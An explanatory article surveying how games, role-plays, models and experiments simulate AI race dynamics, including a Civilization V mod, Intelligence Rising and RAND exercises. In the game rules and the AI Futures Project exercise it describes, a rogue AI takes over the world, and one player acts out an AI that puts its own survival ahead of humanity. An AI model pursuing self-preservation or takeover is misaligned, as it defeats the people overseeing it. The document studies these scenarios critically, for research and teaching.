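# What strategy games and role-play exercises reveal about AI race dynamics

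## What an AI race is and how people simulate one

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first to build much more capable AI, and hurrying can make them less careful about safety. The companies are usually developers such as OpenAI and Google, and the states are usually the United States and China. Researchers have simulated these races since at least 2013, using equations, role-play, strategy games, experiments with paid volunteers and, most recently, simulations with AI systems as the players. They want to know when developers hurry, hide their work, steal or break agreements, and what might stop them.

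### The dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a new system. Each can test it for six more months or ship it now. If both test, they share the market safely and each gains 3 (the numbers here are invented). If both skip testing, they still share the market, but the risk of an accident cuts each developer's expected gain to 1. If only one skips testing, it takes the whole market and gains 4, while the other gains 0.

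A can now decide what to do without knowing what B will choose. Skipping earns A 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 1 instead of 0 if B skips. B reasons the same way, so both skip and each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the self-serving move, here skipping, defection. Both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

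Neither developer has to be reckless for this to happen. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company certain to be first would invest in safety as far as regulation, liability law and customers rewarded it, and that competition can push the same company below that level. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the think tank RAND, applies the dilemma to the United States and China. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In the simplest version of the paper's model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

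The result depends on the payoffs, which people dispute. If the payoff for a developer that skips testing alone is lowered from 4 to 2, because an untested system may also hurt whoever built it, then A should test if it expects B to test, and the problem becomes one of trust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection to the dilemma. It sets out the usual payoff table, then argues that racing raises the risks for the racer too and makes the opponent more likely to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong whose title states its objection, summarizes the popular case for speed as "if we don't build it, then they will". Settling which payoffs describe the real companies requires evidence about how they behave.

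### Why the evidence is thin

Only a few organisations are in the AI race, which makes it hard to study statistically. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a handful of companies, and the states that govern them, hold most of the power to steer AI because computing power is expensive and talent is clustered.

Secrecy also skews the available evidence. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in cyber conflict, where the public record probably overrepresents crude attacks by amateurs because states keep their sophisticated operations quiet. Anyone counting stolen AI models or abandoned safety tests from news reports would presumably face a similar skew. Nor can anyone rerun the last three years with one fewer competitor, or with a treaty in place, and compare the results.

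Games are a way around this, though an expensive one. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend them for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, agrees but warns against using games for any question that real data can already answer. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, list the conditions under which role-play is worthwhile: the outcome depends on several parties' interacting decisions, nobody has a full list of the options, the parties are in conflict, and large changes are likely. An AI race fits these conditions very well.

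### Five kinds of simulation

The simulation closest to ordinary entertainment is a modification of Civilization V, a commercial computer game in which a player leads a civilisation from antiquity into the near future. The modification adds a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One person plays against rivals controlled by the program.

In a tabletop exercise, people take assigned roles for a few hours and decide how to respond as a scenario unfolds. In Intelligence Rising, for example, teams play governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* describes sessions of four to five hours in which players, usually in four teams, sit around a table covered in cards and dice. A tabletop exercise is a kind of wargame, though a wargame need not be about war. US military doctrine, quoted in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming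 in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in an artificial setting, where human players make decisions and respond to the consequences.

Mathematical models can represent an AI race without human players. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams that can each get ahead by skimping on precautions, and calculated how much safety each would keep. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms in their model race even though reaching AGI is, on average, bad for them.

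In paid experiments, real people take part in a simplified race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and had each run an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it a step and a half and paid more immediately. The company further ahead at the end won a prize, but each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Players didn't know when the race would end, because each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last.

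Finally, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the human volunteers' moves with those of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, playing the same game.

| Simulation | Who decides | What is at stake for them | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified strategy game | One person; a program plays the rivals | Winning or losing a game | Whatever the program saves |
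| Tabletop exercise | People in assigned roles, plus the person running the session | A victory condition for the team, usually no money | Notes and memories; for Intelligence Rising, forms covering 17 of 43 games |
| Mathematical model | Nobody; the author writes a rule for imaginary developers | Nothing; the payoffs are assumptions | Every assumption and every step of the derivation |
| Paid experiment | Volunteers recruited online | £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 | Every choice in every round, and a short survey |
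| Language models as players | A model that receives a fresh prompt each round | Nothing; points described in a prompt | Every prompt, reply, move and random seed |

The simulations that leave the best records are also the simplest. Reddie and colleagues treat this as part of an unavoidable trade-off between making a game easy to analyse, realistic and engaging, in which improving one tends to weaken the others. A model is the easiest to analyse, but it can produce what they call "perfect, but perfectly inhuman results", because its author has already assumed how people choose. A detailed role-play feels more like a real decision, but the story it produces is hard to compare with the next one. Engagement matters because players weigh a game's consequences only as far as they care about them, and players who don't care may pick moves at random.

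A language model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues test comprehension before they interpret any choices. For the same reason, they do not offer their results as a substitute for data from human players.

### Who decides what happens

In a tabletop exercise, the players choose actions and a facilitator decides what happens as a result, a step called adjudication. For example, if the team playing the US government announces that it is nationalising an AI company, the rules may not cover whether the engineers stay or whether the work slows down. The facilitator then decides, either by judgement or with the help of dice.

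This gives one person a lot of influence. Avin and colleagues write that outcomes in the earliest, loosely structured role-plays depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", their own picture of how AI and politics work. Later versions added more rules, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues still report small differences between facilitators, for instance over nationalisation and how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. Tecott notes that adjudicators often work in a hurry and out of sight, with teaching or research aims of their own, and sometimes steer a game towards the outcome they want.

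In the paid experiment, software determines outcomes using a published formula. This removes the facilitator's discretion, so players cannot try anything the designer did not anticipate. For example, two volunteers who wanted to sign a safety agreement could not, because the software had no option for it.

### Three purposes, three kinds of conclusion

People run games to teach, to explore possibilities or to test a hypothesis. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) complain in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that game designers and players often mistake exploratory games for tests of a hypothesis.

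A teaching game supports conclusions about its players, such as whether they understand deterrence better after playing. An exploratory game can show which facts the players badly wanted but lacked. It can also show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Goldblum and Reddie say that a game played once gives "a" potential future, with no grounds for calling it the most likely one.

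Testing a hypothesis requires much more. To find out whether inspections reduce racing, a researcher would need to run many games with inspections and many that are otherwise identical but have none, and assign players to one set or the other at random. A difference in racing between the two sets would then be evidence that inspections affect it, at least in that game.

Many AI race games serve more than one purpose, and those purposes conflict. Tecott points out that a designer who wants players to leave worried about escalation may build a different game from one who wants to learn whether escalation happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game that is also useful for exploring futures. Their account of it is therefore useful for identifying what could happen, but much less useful for estimating how often it would.

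Even a controlled experiment can shift from testing a hypothesis to generating one. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main prediction that people would play more safely when constant Unsafe play carried a 90% chance of a setback than when it carried 60%. They found no significant difference. The result in their title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, may well be right, but it came from later exploration of the same data rather than a planned test.

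### What recurs, and what that is worth

Two important questions for all of these simulations are which behaviours keep turning up and what that shows about real companies and governments.

A built-in result is an outcome that follows from the rules, the scenario or the facilitator, so it reveals nothing about the players. Monopoly played to the end, for example, always leaves one player rich and the rest bankrupt, because the rules remove players until one remains. But how hard a player bargains over the last orange street can reveal something about her, because the rules leave that to her. Whether she would bargain as hard when selling her house is a question of external validity, which is how far behaviour in a game or experiment also holds for the real situation it represents.

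The results of an AI race game can come partly from its rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. The players' choices also contributed, since they could have acted sooner. But because all 43 games shared this rule, they provide much weaker evidence than 43 independent observations would.

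Payoffs can have the same effect less visibly. In the paid experiment, two players who choose Safe throughout a race of nine rounds, the expected length, earn 59 points each, counting half the prize. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 68 each if there is no setback. In the version where constant Unsafe play carries a 60% chance of a setback, their average falls to about 27 points, so both would do better choosing Safe. In the version with a 10% chance, the average is about 61, slightly more than two Safe players earn. Two players who always choose Unsafe in that version are not caught in the race dilemma, because the payoffs make Unsafe the better joint choice.

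Even when the rules leave players free to choose, they may not act as the people they represent would. Choosing players who resemble those people should help, and in at least 10 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance. But players were recruited largely by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk, so their shared background may have shaped their play as much as their assigned roles did. Even players with relevant jobs don't face the real stakes in a game. Tecott grants that wargames may come closer to real decisions than surveys do, but calls it a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would with cities and millions of lives at stake.

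## A superintelligence race inside Civilization V

In January 2018 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, released a free modification of Civilization V in which players race to build superintelligence. Shai Shapira developed it, and the project was managed by Shahar Avin, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper on role-play. CSER offered one version for the standard game and another for its Brave New World expansion.

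Avin made the mod partly to interest people with the right skills in AI safety, as he explains in The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*. He also told MIT Technology Review, in *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, that the team wanted to test its own concepts by putting them into "a restricted yet rich world simulator" and to see how players handled the decisions.

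### The rules

In ordinary Civilization V, a player builds cities and works through a technology tree, a fixed chart showing which inventions must come before others. One way to win is to launch a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The modification replaces the spaceship victory with one that goes to the first player to collect a set number of AI research points.

The new technologies arrive late in the game. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* names two of them, Machine Learning and Orthogonality Thesis, the latter being the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a foolish one. They let players construct new buildings such as AI research labs and Deep Blue, a special building that speeds up AI research and is named after IBM's chess computer. PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5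 superintelligence mod* reported that the creators suggested starting in the modern era, since nothing changes before this stage.

Research labs bring their owner closer to victory, and another technology, militarised AI, strengthens its owner's army, but both put every player at risk. According to *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, a hands-on review in Rock, Paper, Shotgun, every research lab on the map raises a shared counter of AI risk, and militarised AI raises it much more. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over the world and every player loses.

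Safety labs slow the counter. Players can build them in their own cities or pay city-states, the small neutral cities on the map, to build them. But the technology for safety labs comes long after the one for research labs, so for a while players can add to the danger with no way to reduce it.

### A rival that ignores safety

Suppose a player and her one rival have five research labs each. Every lab earns its owner 2 research points a turn and adds 1 point to the shared counter, which stands at 400. Both sides need another 500 research points to win, and both can afford three more buildings. A safety lab lowers the counter's rise by 1 point a turn. (Apart from the limit of 800, these numbers are invented.)

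| The player builds | The rival builds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 safety labs | 3 safety labs | Both reach the target on turn 50, with the counter at 600 |
| 3 research labs | 3 safety labs | The player wins on turn 32, with the counter at 720 |
| 3 safety labs | 3 research labs | The rival wins on turn 32, with the counter at 720 |
| 3 research labs | 3 research labs | The counter fills on turn 25 and everyone loses |

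If the rival builds only research labs, the player loses whatever she does. Her safety labs would save the world just long enough for the rival to win. Avin told The Verge that he considers spending on AI safety "in some sense altruistic" and that the team deliberately made the game reflect this.

In Civilization, a rival's victory also counts as a defeat. To a player who only wants to win, losing to a rival on turn 32 is as bad as human extinction on turn 25. Building more research labs therefore never leaves her worse off, and it wins her the game if the rival cares about safety. A real government surely faces a different choice, because if it lost the race to a safe foreign superintelligence, it might be very unhappy, but its citizens would be alive. A player who takes the story seriously would build the safety labs, though the scoring gives her no reason to.

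She could also outbuild the rival in both research and safety. With four more research labs and three safety labs, she would win on turn 28 with the counter at 792. That takes seven new buildings to the rival's three, so it works only for a player who is already well ahead. Paying city-states for safety labs would spare her own cities some of the work.

She could also negotiate. According to the summary of a talk by Avin, reprinted by the technology project directory Civic Tech Field Guide, players can agree AI treaties with other civilisations. If both sides built safety labs under such a treaty, the result would be the first row of the table, where each has an equal chance of winning and nobody dies. But she would be negotiating with a computer program, and Gizmodo wrote in its coverage of the release that the game's computer-run diplomacy "sucks".

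Finally, she could attack the rival and capture its cities, which would slow its research. Militarised AI would make the war easier to win, but it would also raise the counter, and the war would use up money and production that could have gone into safety labs.

With the numbers above, a lone developer adds 250 points of risk whether she finishes in 50 turns with five labs or in 25 turns with ten. If the game works roughly like this, the danger comes from having several developers, each adding risk while only one of them can win, and from building research labs before safety labs are available, rather than from speed itself. In the paid experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, by contrast, the faster move itself adds risk.

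### What happened when people played

The reviewer for Rock, Paper, Shotgun didn't feel any pressure to race. He was playing on "prince", a difficulty level he finds a little too easy, and his technology was soon far ahead of his neighbours'. He wasn't tempted to use militarised AI because he didn't need it, and he saw no reason to build an unsafe number of research labs when he could wait for safety labs. He thought a closer game would have made the choice interesting, but he finds the next difficulty level far too hard.

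Avin, by contrast, told The Verge that managing AI risk became surprisingly hard when his civilisation was stuck between two aggressive neighbours, because his resources went into fighting wars.

Both accounts fit the arithmetic above and the argument of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield that competition reduces spending on safety. But they are anecdotes from two people, one of whom ran the project. The rules also make both results likely, because a player with a big lead can wait with less risk of losing, and a player at war has less to spend on everything, including safety.

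CSER does not appear to have published systematic data on how people played, such as how many built safety labs, how often the counter filled, or whether players behaved differently when they were behind. The closest substitute is a line in the talk summary reprinted by Civic Tech Field Guide, which reports that a closed group of testers had mixed responses and that some of the abstract ideas were difficult to make concrete. Outsiders therefore have no results to check for the second half of the research aim, finding out how players respond.

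The outreach had problems too. The reviewer found only a few relevant quotations as he unlocked the new technologies. He discovered after finishing that the detailed explanations were in the game's built-in encyclopedia, where he suspected most players would miss them. He would have liked an AI adviser who raised the arguments at the right moments.

### Certain doom, with a number attached

Michael Cook, a game researcher who created Angelina, a program that designs games, criticised the project in a post called "Scientific Victory" on his site Games by Angelina. *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes the post at length. Cook mainly objects that the rogue AI always takes over unless players prevent it, when the game could have made a takeover only a possibility. He thinks players will conclude that any experimenting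 with AI leads to the end of civilisation. In his view, the Cambridge name makes this worse by lending academic authority to what would otherwise be a hobbyist's invention. He also notes that players prevent the takeover by building safety labs, which he assumes CSER modelled on itself. Rock, Paper, Shotgun quotes him calling the project "a branding activity for the lab".

Nobody at CSER appears to have replied to Cook directly, though Avin addressed a similar worry in comments to MIT Technology Review. He accepted that the game could feed fears about AI, but argued that players also see "the range of tools at their disposal to mitigate it". That answers the charge of fearmongering better than it answers Cook's complaint about certainty, because players can have good tools against a disaster and still come away with a false idea of how likely it was.

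A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion defends the designers by arguing that if a disaster is very unlikely, most people will never see it in a game they play a few times, so any game about it will probably exaggerate the risk. This seems right, and it's a good reason not to treat the frequency of catastrophe in any such game as an estimate of the real risk.

The reviewer for Rock, Paper, Shotgun did not think the game exaggerated the threat, though he acknowledged that the view behind it was far from a scientific consensus. He objected that players can see exactly when the disaster will happen, while much of the real danger comes from nobody knowing. This matters for how people race. In the example above, a player can safely let the counter climb to 792. If the fatal level were hidden, and equally likely to be any whole number from 401 to 800, the same strategy would end in extinction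 98% of the time. With a visible limit, a player who destroys the world has either miscounted or been pushed past it by rivals. The game therefore leaves out gambling, which is much of what people fear from real developers.

The reviewer conceded that a hidden limit would make the game miserable to play, since it could end without warning after many hours. More generally, Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that there is no reason to expect entertaining fiction to be a useful guide to the future, and he lists similar limitations for video games.

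The technology tree also has built-in assumptions. Another commenter in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* complains that every civilisation has to make the same discoveries in the same order. In the modification, nobody can therefore work on safety first. The reviewer thought this delay was realistic, and many people who work on AI safety would agree with him. But players' choices can't be evidence for it, because the game doesn't let them start safety work any earlier.

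### A different rule in Stellaris

AI carries a different kind of risk in Stellaris, a 2016 commercial game about running a galactic empire. According to a player in the same MetaFilter discussion, an empire that relies heavily on intelligent machines without giving them citizenship may face an uprising, in which the machines seize several of its planets and start a civil war. They may go on to attack other species, but might spare one that gave its own machines rights.

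Here the harm falls first on whoever took the risk, and it may never come. One commenter had never seen an uprising and guessed the odds at about one in five. A careful player gains from her own precautions and may even benefit if a careless rival's empire splits in two. She has little reason to contribute to a neighbour's safety and much less reason to fear its haste. The designers of the two games built in different answers to a question that also divides people who study the real race: whether an AI accident would mainly hurt the company or country that caused it, or everyone.

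### What a game against a program can show

Building the modification forced CSER's researchers to turn general worries into exact rules about who creates risk, who spends resources to reduce it, when safety research becomes possible and what counts as winning. That is a useful test of whether the ideas fit together. Playing the game can also reveal effects that nobody wrote into the rules. Avin was surprised by the two aggressive neighbours because war crowded out safety research, which drew on the same cities.

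The game can't show how rivals behave, because its rivals are computer programs. If one skips safety research or turns down a treaty, it does so because of how someone wrote its code. The human player's behaviour is more informative, but she knows she is playing against software and can start again tomorrow. She won't lose friends by betraying a computer opponent, and she is probably playing for fun.

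A fixed program is useful for research because every player can face the same opponents from the same starting position, which is impossible when the opponents are people. A researcher could have given half the players a visible risk limit and half a hidden one, then recorded how many research labs each group built. This would have tested whether uncertainty slows people down, though only when the rival is a machine.

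Avin says simulation games offer an enormous number of combinations to explore but are limited by what designers can represent with their skills and money. He also argues that experts and the public need to explore AI's future together, which a person alone at a computer can't do. He therefore came to prefer role-play and turned to Intelligence Rising, where other people play the rivals.

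## How three tabletop exercises are run

In July 2017, before the Civilization modification came out, Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford that has since closed. He role-played the future of AI with two people there, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. Their game "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the exercise that grew out of this visit.

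Two other organisations regularly run exercises about advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has one player act as the AI. RAND has its players simulate a meeting of the US president's security advisers. The organisers of the three exercises let players decide very different things.

### From free play to four teams

For the first two years of what became Intelligence Rising, players could take almost any role and try almost anything. Avin and colleagues tested roles such as armies, health ministries, robot makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations, in games with 3 to 70 players. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years.

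Players were asked to be realistic but not too cautious. About one in ten of their actions was supposed to be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This rule is useful because if everyone always makes the likeliest move, nothing surprising happens, which is itself very unlikely.

In one game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a fairly contented population living on a universal basic income, and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. AGI had been built, and insiders put the chance that it was safe at between 25% and 75%.

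Avin and colleagues found it hard to spot patterns across these games because they had so little in common. In September 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day workshop and wrote proper rules. Their first structured version had eight roles, for the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese technology company).

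Later versions kept the four teams (two governments and two companies), usually with two or three people in each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in the free-form games, teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it rarely changed the outcome. They think this helps explain why so few teams can still produce a plausible story. But a facilitator decided how much those teams could achieve, so the result may partly reflect facilitators' judgment.

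During the pandemic, the designers moved the game online, to Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and added conditions for winning and losing. In-person play resumed in 2022, but players still followed the game on laptops and phones. The companies in the game have also changed to reflect current events. By 2025, a team might play OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and the facilitator could add another company if there were enough players, according to Axios.

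### One turn, step by step

Each turn covers two years and begins with negotiation. Alphabet's players might lobby the US government for a research subsidy while Tencent's players agree on a joint plan with the Chinese government.

Each team then chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. An action can be a law, a trade ban, a bribe, a naval blockade or anything else the players think of. The designers allowed only two actions to make attention scarce. A US team that uses one on the next election and the other on hacking Tencent has none left for regulating AI.

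Next, each team divides its research capacity among projects on the technology tree. The tree has two lanes with several levels each, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Along the way, players can develop applications, such as software that finds security flaws or weapons that choose their own targets, and spend capacity on safety research.

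In the 2019 version, the facilitator rolled one die for each unit of AI talent a team put into a project. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six (the threshold is invented). A company with four units then succeeds 52% of the time. If it hires one unit away from an equally strong rival, its chance rises to 60% and the rival's falls to 42%. Under a rule like this, poaching both helps the company and hurts its rival, so it isn't surprising that players compete for talent. In the later version, research capacity also includes data and computing power.

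Teams can keep any policy action or research project secret. They all commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator works out all the results at once. A company can therefore sign a safety treaty in public and break it in the same turn without the other teams noticing.

The facilitator judges the policy actions using four numbers that each team has throughout the game: soft power (roughly influence and reputation), hard power (military strength), cyber power and a budget. If China secretly tries to break into Alphabet's research lab, for example, the facilitator compares China's cyber power with Alphabet's and rolls dice. Alphabet and the US government can use an action beforehand to pool their cyber power in defence, but the break-in may still succeed. If it does, the facilitator can tell China's players privately.

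Finally, the facilitator narrates what has happened to the world. New applications create "concerns", the game's term for harmful side effects such as disinformation or unemployment, which players can reduce with later actions. Concerns and hostile acts lower a shared score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The United States holds a presidential election after every second turn. The facilitator decides the result with dice, taking into account factors such as the economy, unrest and foreign interference, and the US players may then have to play a president from the other party.

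The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had assumed, and a short timeline also kept the world's politics recognisable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the exaggerated pace turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates. This reflects well on the game as a teaching tool, but the match was luck rather than a forecast, since the designers hadn't meant the pace to be accurate.

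### Winning, losing and the last roll

Each team has its own victory conditions, and some outcomes make every team lose. A government can win by building up soft, hard or cyber power. Occasionally one side gains such a large advantage, for example in cyber power, that the game ends before anyone has built the most advanced AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising "implicitly zero sum, not explicitly". No rule makes one team's gain another's loss, but players tend to treat it that way. In the Civilization modification, by contrast, a rival's victory always counts as a defeat. Players of Intelligence Rising can imagine an ending that suits both Washington and Beijing, and can discuss it with the people playing the other side.

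Most games run until someone reaches the top of the technology tree, where research leads to one of two forms of radically transformative AI. This is the game's term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One form is AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals. The other is a large collection of AI services that together can do almost any task without being one agent.

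Such a system may be unsafe, so the facilitator almost always gives a team the option to wait before deploying it. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the AI is safe. When several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone.

If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (again an invented figure), two systems would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe only 51% of the time. So deploying several systems is more dangerous than deploying one, even if every team is equally careful. Players can improve their chances through safety research, but the facilitator typically still rolls the dice, even when a treaty holds and everyone slows down until they can verify that the AI is safe.

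### How three people remembered 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri based their 2025 paper on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Avin facilitated 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. The paper excludes games that used a set of policy options introduced in 2023.

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who worry about AI. These games had 20 to 60 participants each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 participants.

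| Who arranged the game | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and other non-profit organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Others | 3 |

(The paper says that 22 of these 38 games were paid workshops and 17 were free, which makes 39, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

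Nearly half of the games, 21, took place in the United Kingdom. Seven were in the United States, seven elsewhere and eight entirely online. Singapore is the only listed location in Asia, so most of the people who played the Chinese government were probably Europeans or Americans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, though they aren't sure that comfort made anyone more accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one.

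Expertise was more common. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players who knew the field. In ten or more games, most players already worked on AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so.

After each game, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form with a short history of the session and a rating of how strongly each of eleven themes, such as espionage or military threats, had featured. They have forms for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

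Saeri, who hadn't facilitated any of the games, gave each of the other three a document containing their own old forms. Each then separately wrote answers to three questions about what decision-makers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed their views. Saeri then led a session in which they put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and discussed the groups. Most of what the paper reports about players' behaviour comes from this session.

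Writing separately first was a good precaution, since the most talkative person's memories might otherwise have influenced everyone else's. But the three had designed the game together and swapped lessons for years, so, as they acknowledge, their reflections were not fully independent. Some of the games had also taken place nearly four years earlier. Statements that something happened "in most games" or "in quite a few games" are therefore informed people's recollections, and nobody can convert them into percentages.

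Players probably remember different things than facilitators, who know all the secrets. CSER says that the team also surveys participants before and after games. A survey that asked players what they had expected their rivals to do could show how often a team raced because it misjudged another, which facilitators can only guess at.

### A person plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, no one plays the AI. Teams build it, and it turns out safe or unsafe at the end. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a participant plays the AI.

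Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes taking that seat in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He joined about a dozen people in a conference room. The players acting as the US president and chief of staff sat across from him, and one man on his left played everyone who works on AI safety.

Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. A facilitator guided the game, and AI improved at a fixed pace whatever the players did. Adler's character became more capable every round, including at training even more powerful AIs. The other players pursued their own characters' goals, drawing on their experience in fields such as AI and national security.

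At the start, Adler rolled dice to find out what his character, an AI, valued. The roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but was supposed to put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it ever had to choose.

Michael Cook complained that the Civilization modification made an AI takeover certain unless players prevented it. The AI Futures Project's rule is better in this respect because the AI may turn out to share human values, in which case the danger has to come from something else. But the organisers still choose which outcomes the dice can produce and how likely each one is.

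Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have better plans than his. A game with a human in this role may therefore make the AI too easy to stop. But it could also make the AI too quick to act. Adler thought he had "maybe the most interesting role", and someone with an afternoon to play a rogue AI will presumably try something interesting, while a real system with the same values might sit quietly and do its work for years.

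Adler writes that the role gave him a perspective on what it's like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what people want. According to the essay's title, the game changed how he thinks about AI risk. He already worked in the field and believed that nobody yet knew how to make AI systems behave as intended, so his change in thinking suggests that the exercise can teach experienced people something. The game isn't evidence that a real AI would put its own survival first, because Adler's character got that preference from dice.

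The facilitator again has a lot of influence. *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* is a LessWrong post about designing a similar game for a large group. A commenter who had played both games says that the AI Futures game took more than six hours and the large-group game an hour and a half, and that they had perhaps learned about as much from each. In both, they wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but the facilitator had to make quick decisions.

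### From game to forecast and back

Adler's game took its pace of AI progress from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In the story, AI assistants speed up the leading American company's search for better AI methods by 50% in early 2026 and have tripled its speed by January 2027, when a Chinese rival is trying to catch up.

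The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, trends in the data, experience at OpenAI and comments from more than 100 people. The writers wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. In the first ending, the race continues. They added a second, in which the leading developers slow down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

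Games suit this way of working because the writer can watch somebody try to win on China's behalf after an American breakthrough. A writer working alone has to invent China's response and may well choose whatever keeps the plot moving. The writers say their exercise is valuable in the same way that gaming out a war over Taiwan is valuable for the US military.

But the influence now runs in both directions. Earlier games helped to shape the scenario, and the scenario sets the pace of later games such as Adler's. If players in those games end up racing much as the characters in *AI 2027* do, this is only weak support for the forecast, because its assumptions about speed were already in the rules. (The group has also used at least one variant that starts with a more cautious US government.)

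Even with these problems, a count of how the games ended would be useful. If two thirds had ended in catastrophe, for example, one could ask whether that still happened when the dice gave the AI good values. No such count seems to be public, and Adler's session is only one game with one dice roll.

### Advising the president

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all the players are on the same side, so they don't race each other. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

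The session takes two hours and requires no preparation. An expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared and agree what to recommend to the president. Then the story jumps forward, the crisis usually gets worse, and the players repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendations.

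Players represent the interests of their assigned office, but they don't have to imitate the person who holds it. Dedicated notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several sessions of the same scenario. The analysts look for questions that the players' advice depended on, abilities the players wished the government had, and plans they wished already existed.

Smith and colleagues justify the format by arguing that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to rehearse some of them. Rich Girven of RAND says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. The method suits this modest goal because a group can discover that it has no plan for an emergency without knowing how likely the emergency is.

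### Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario deals most directly with a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

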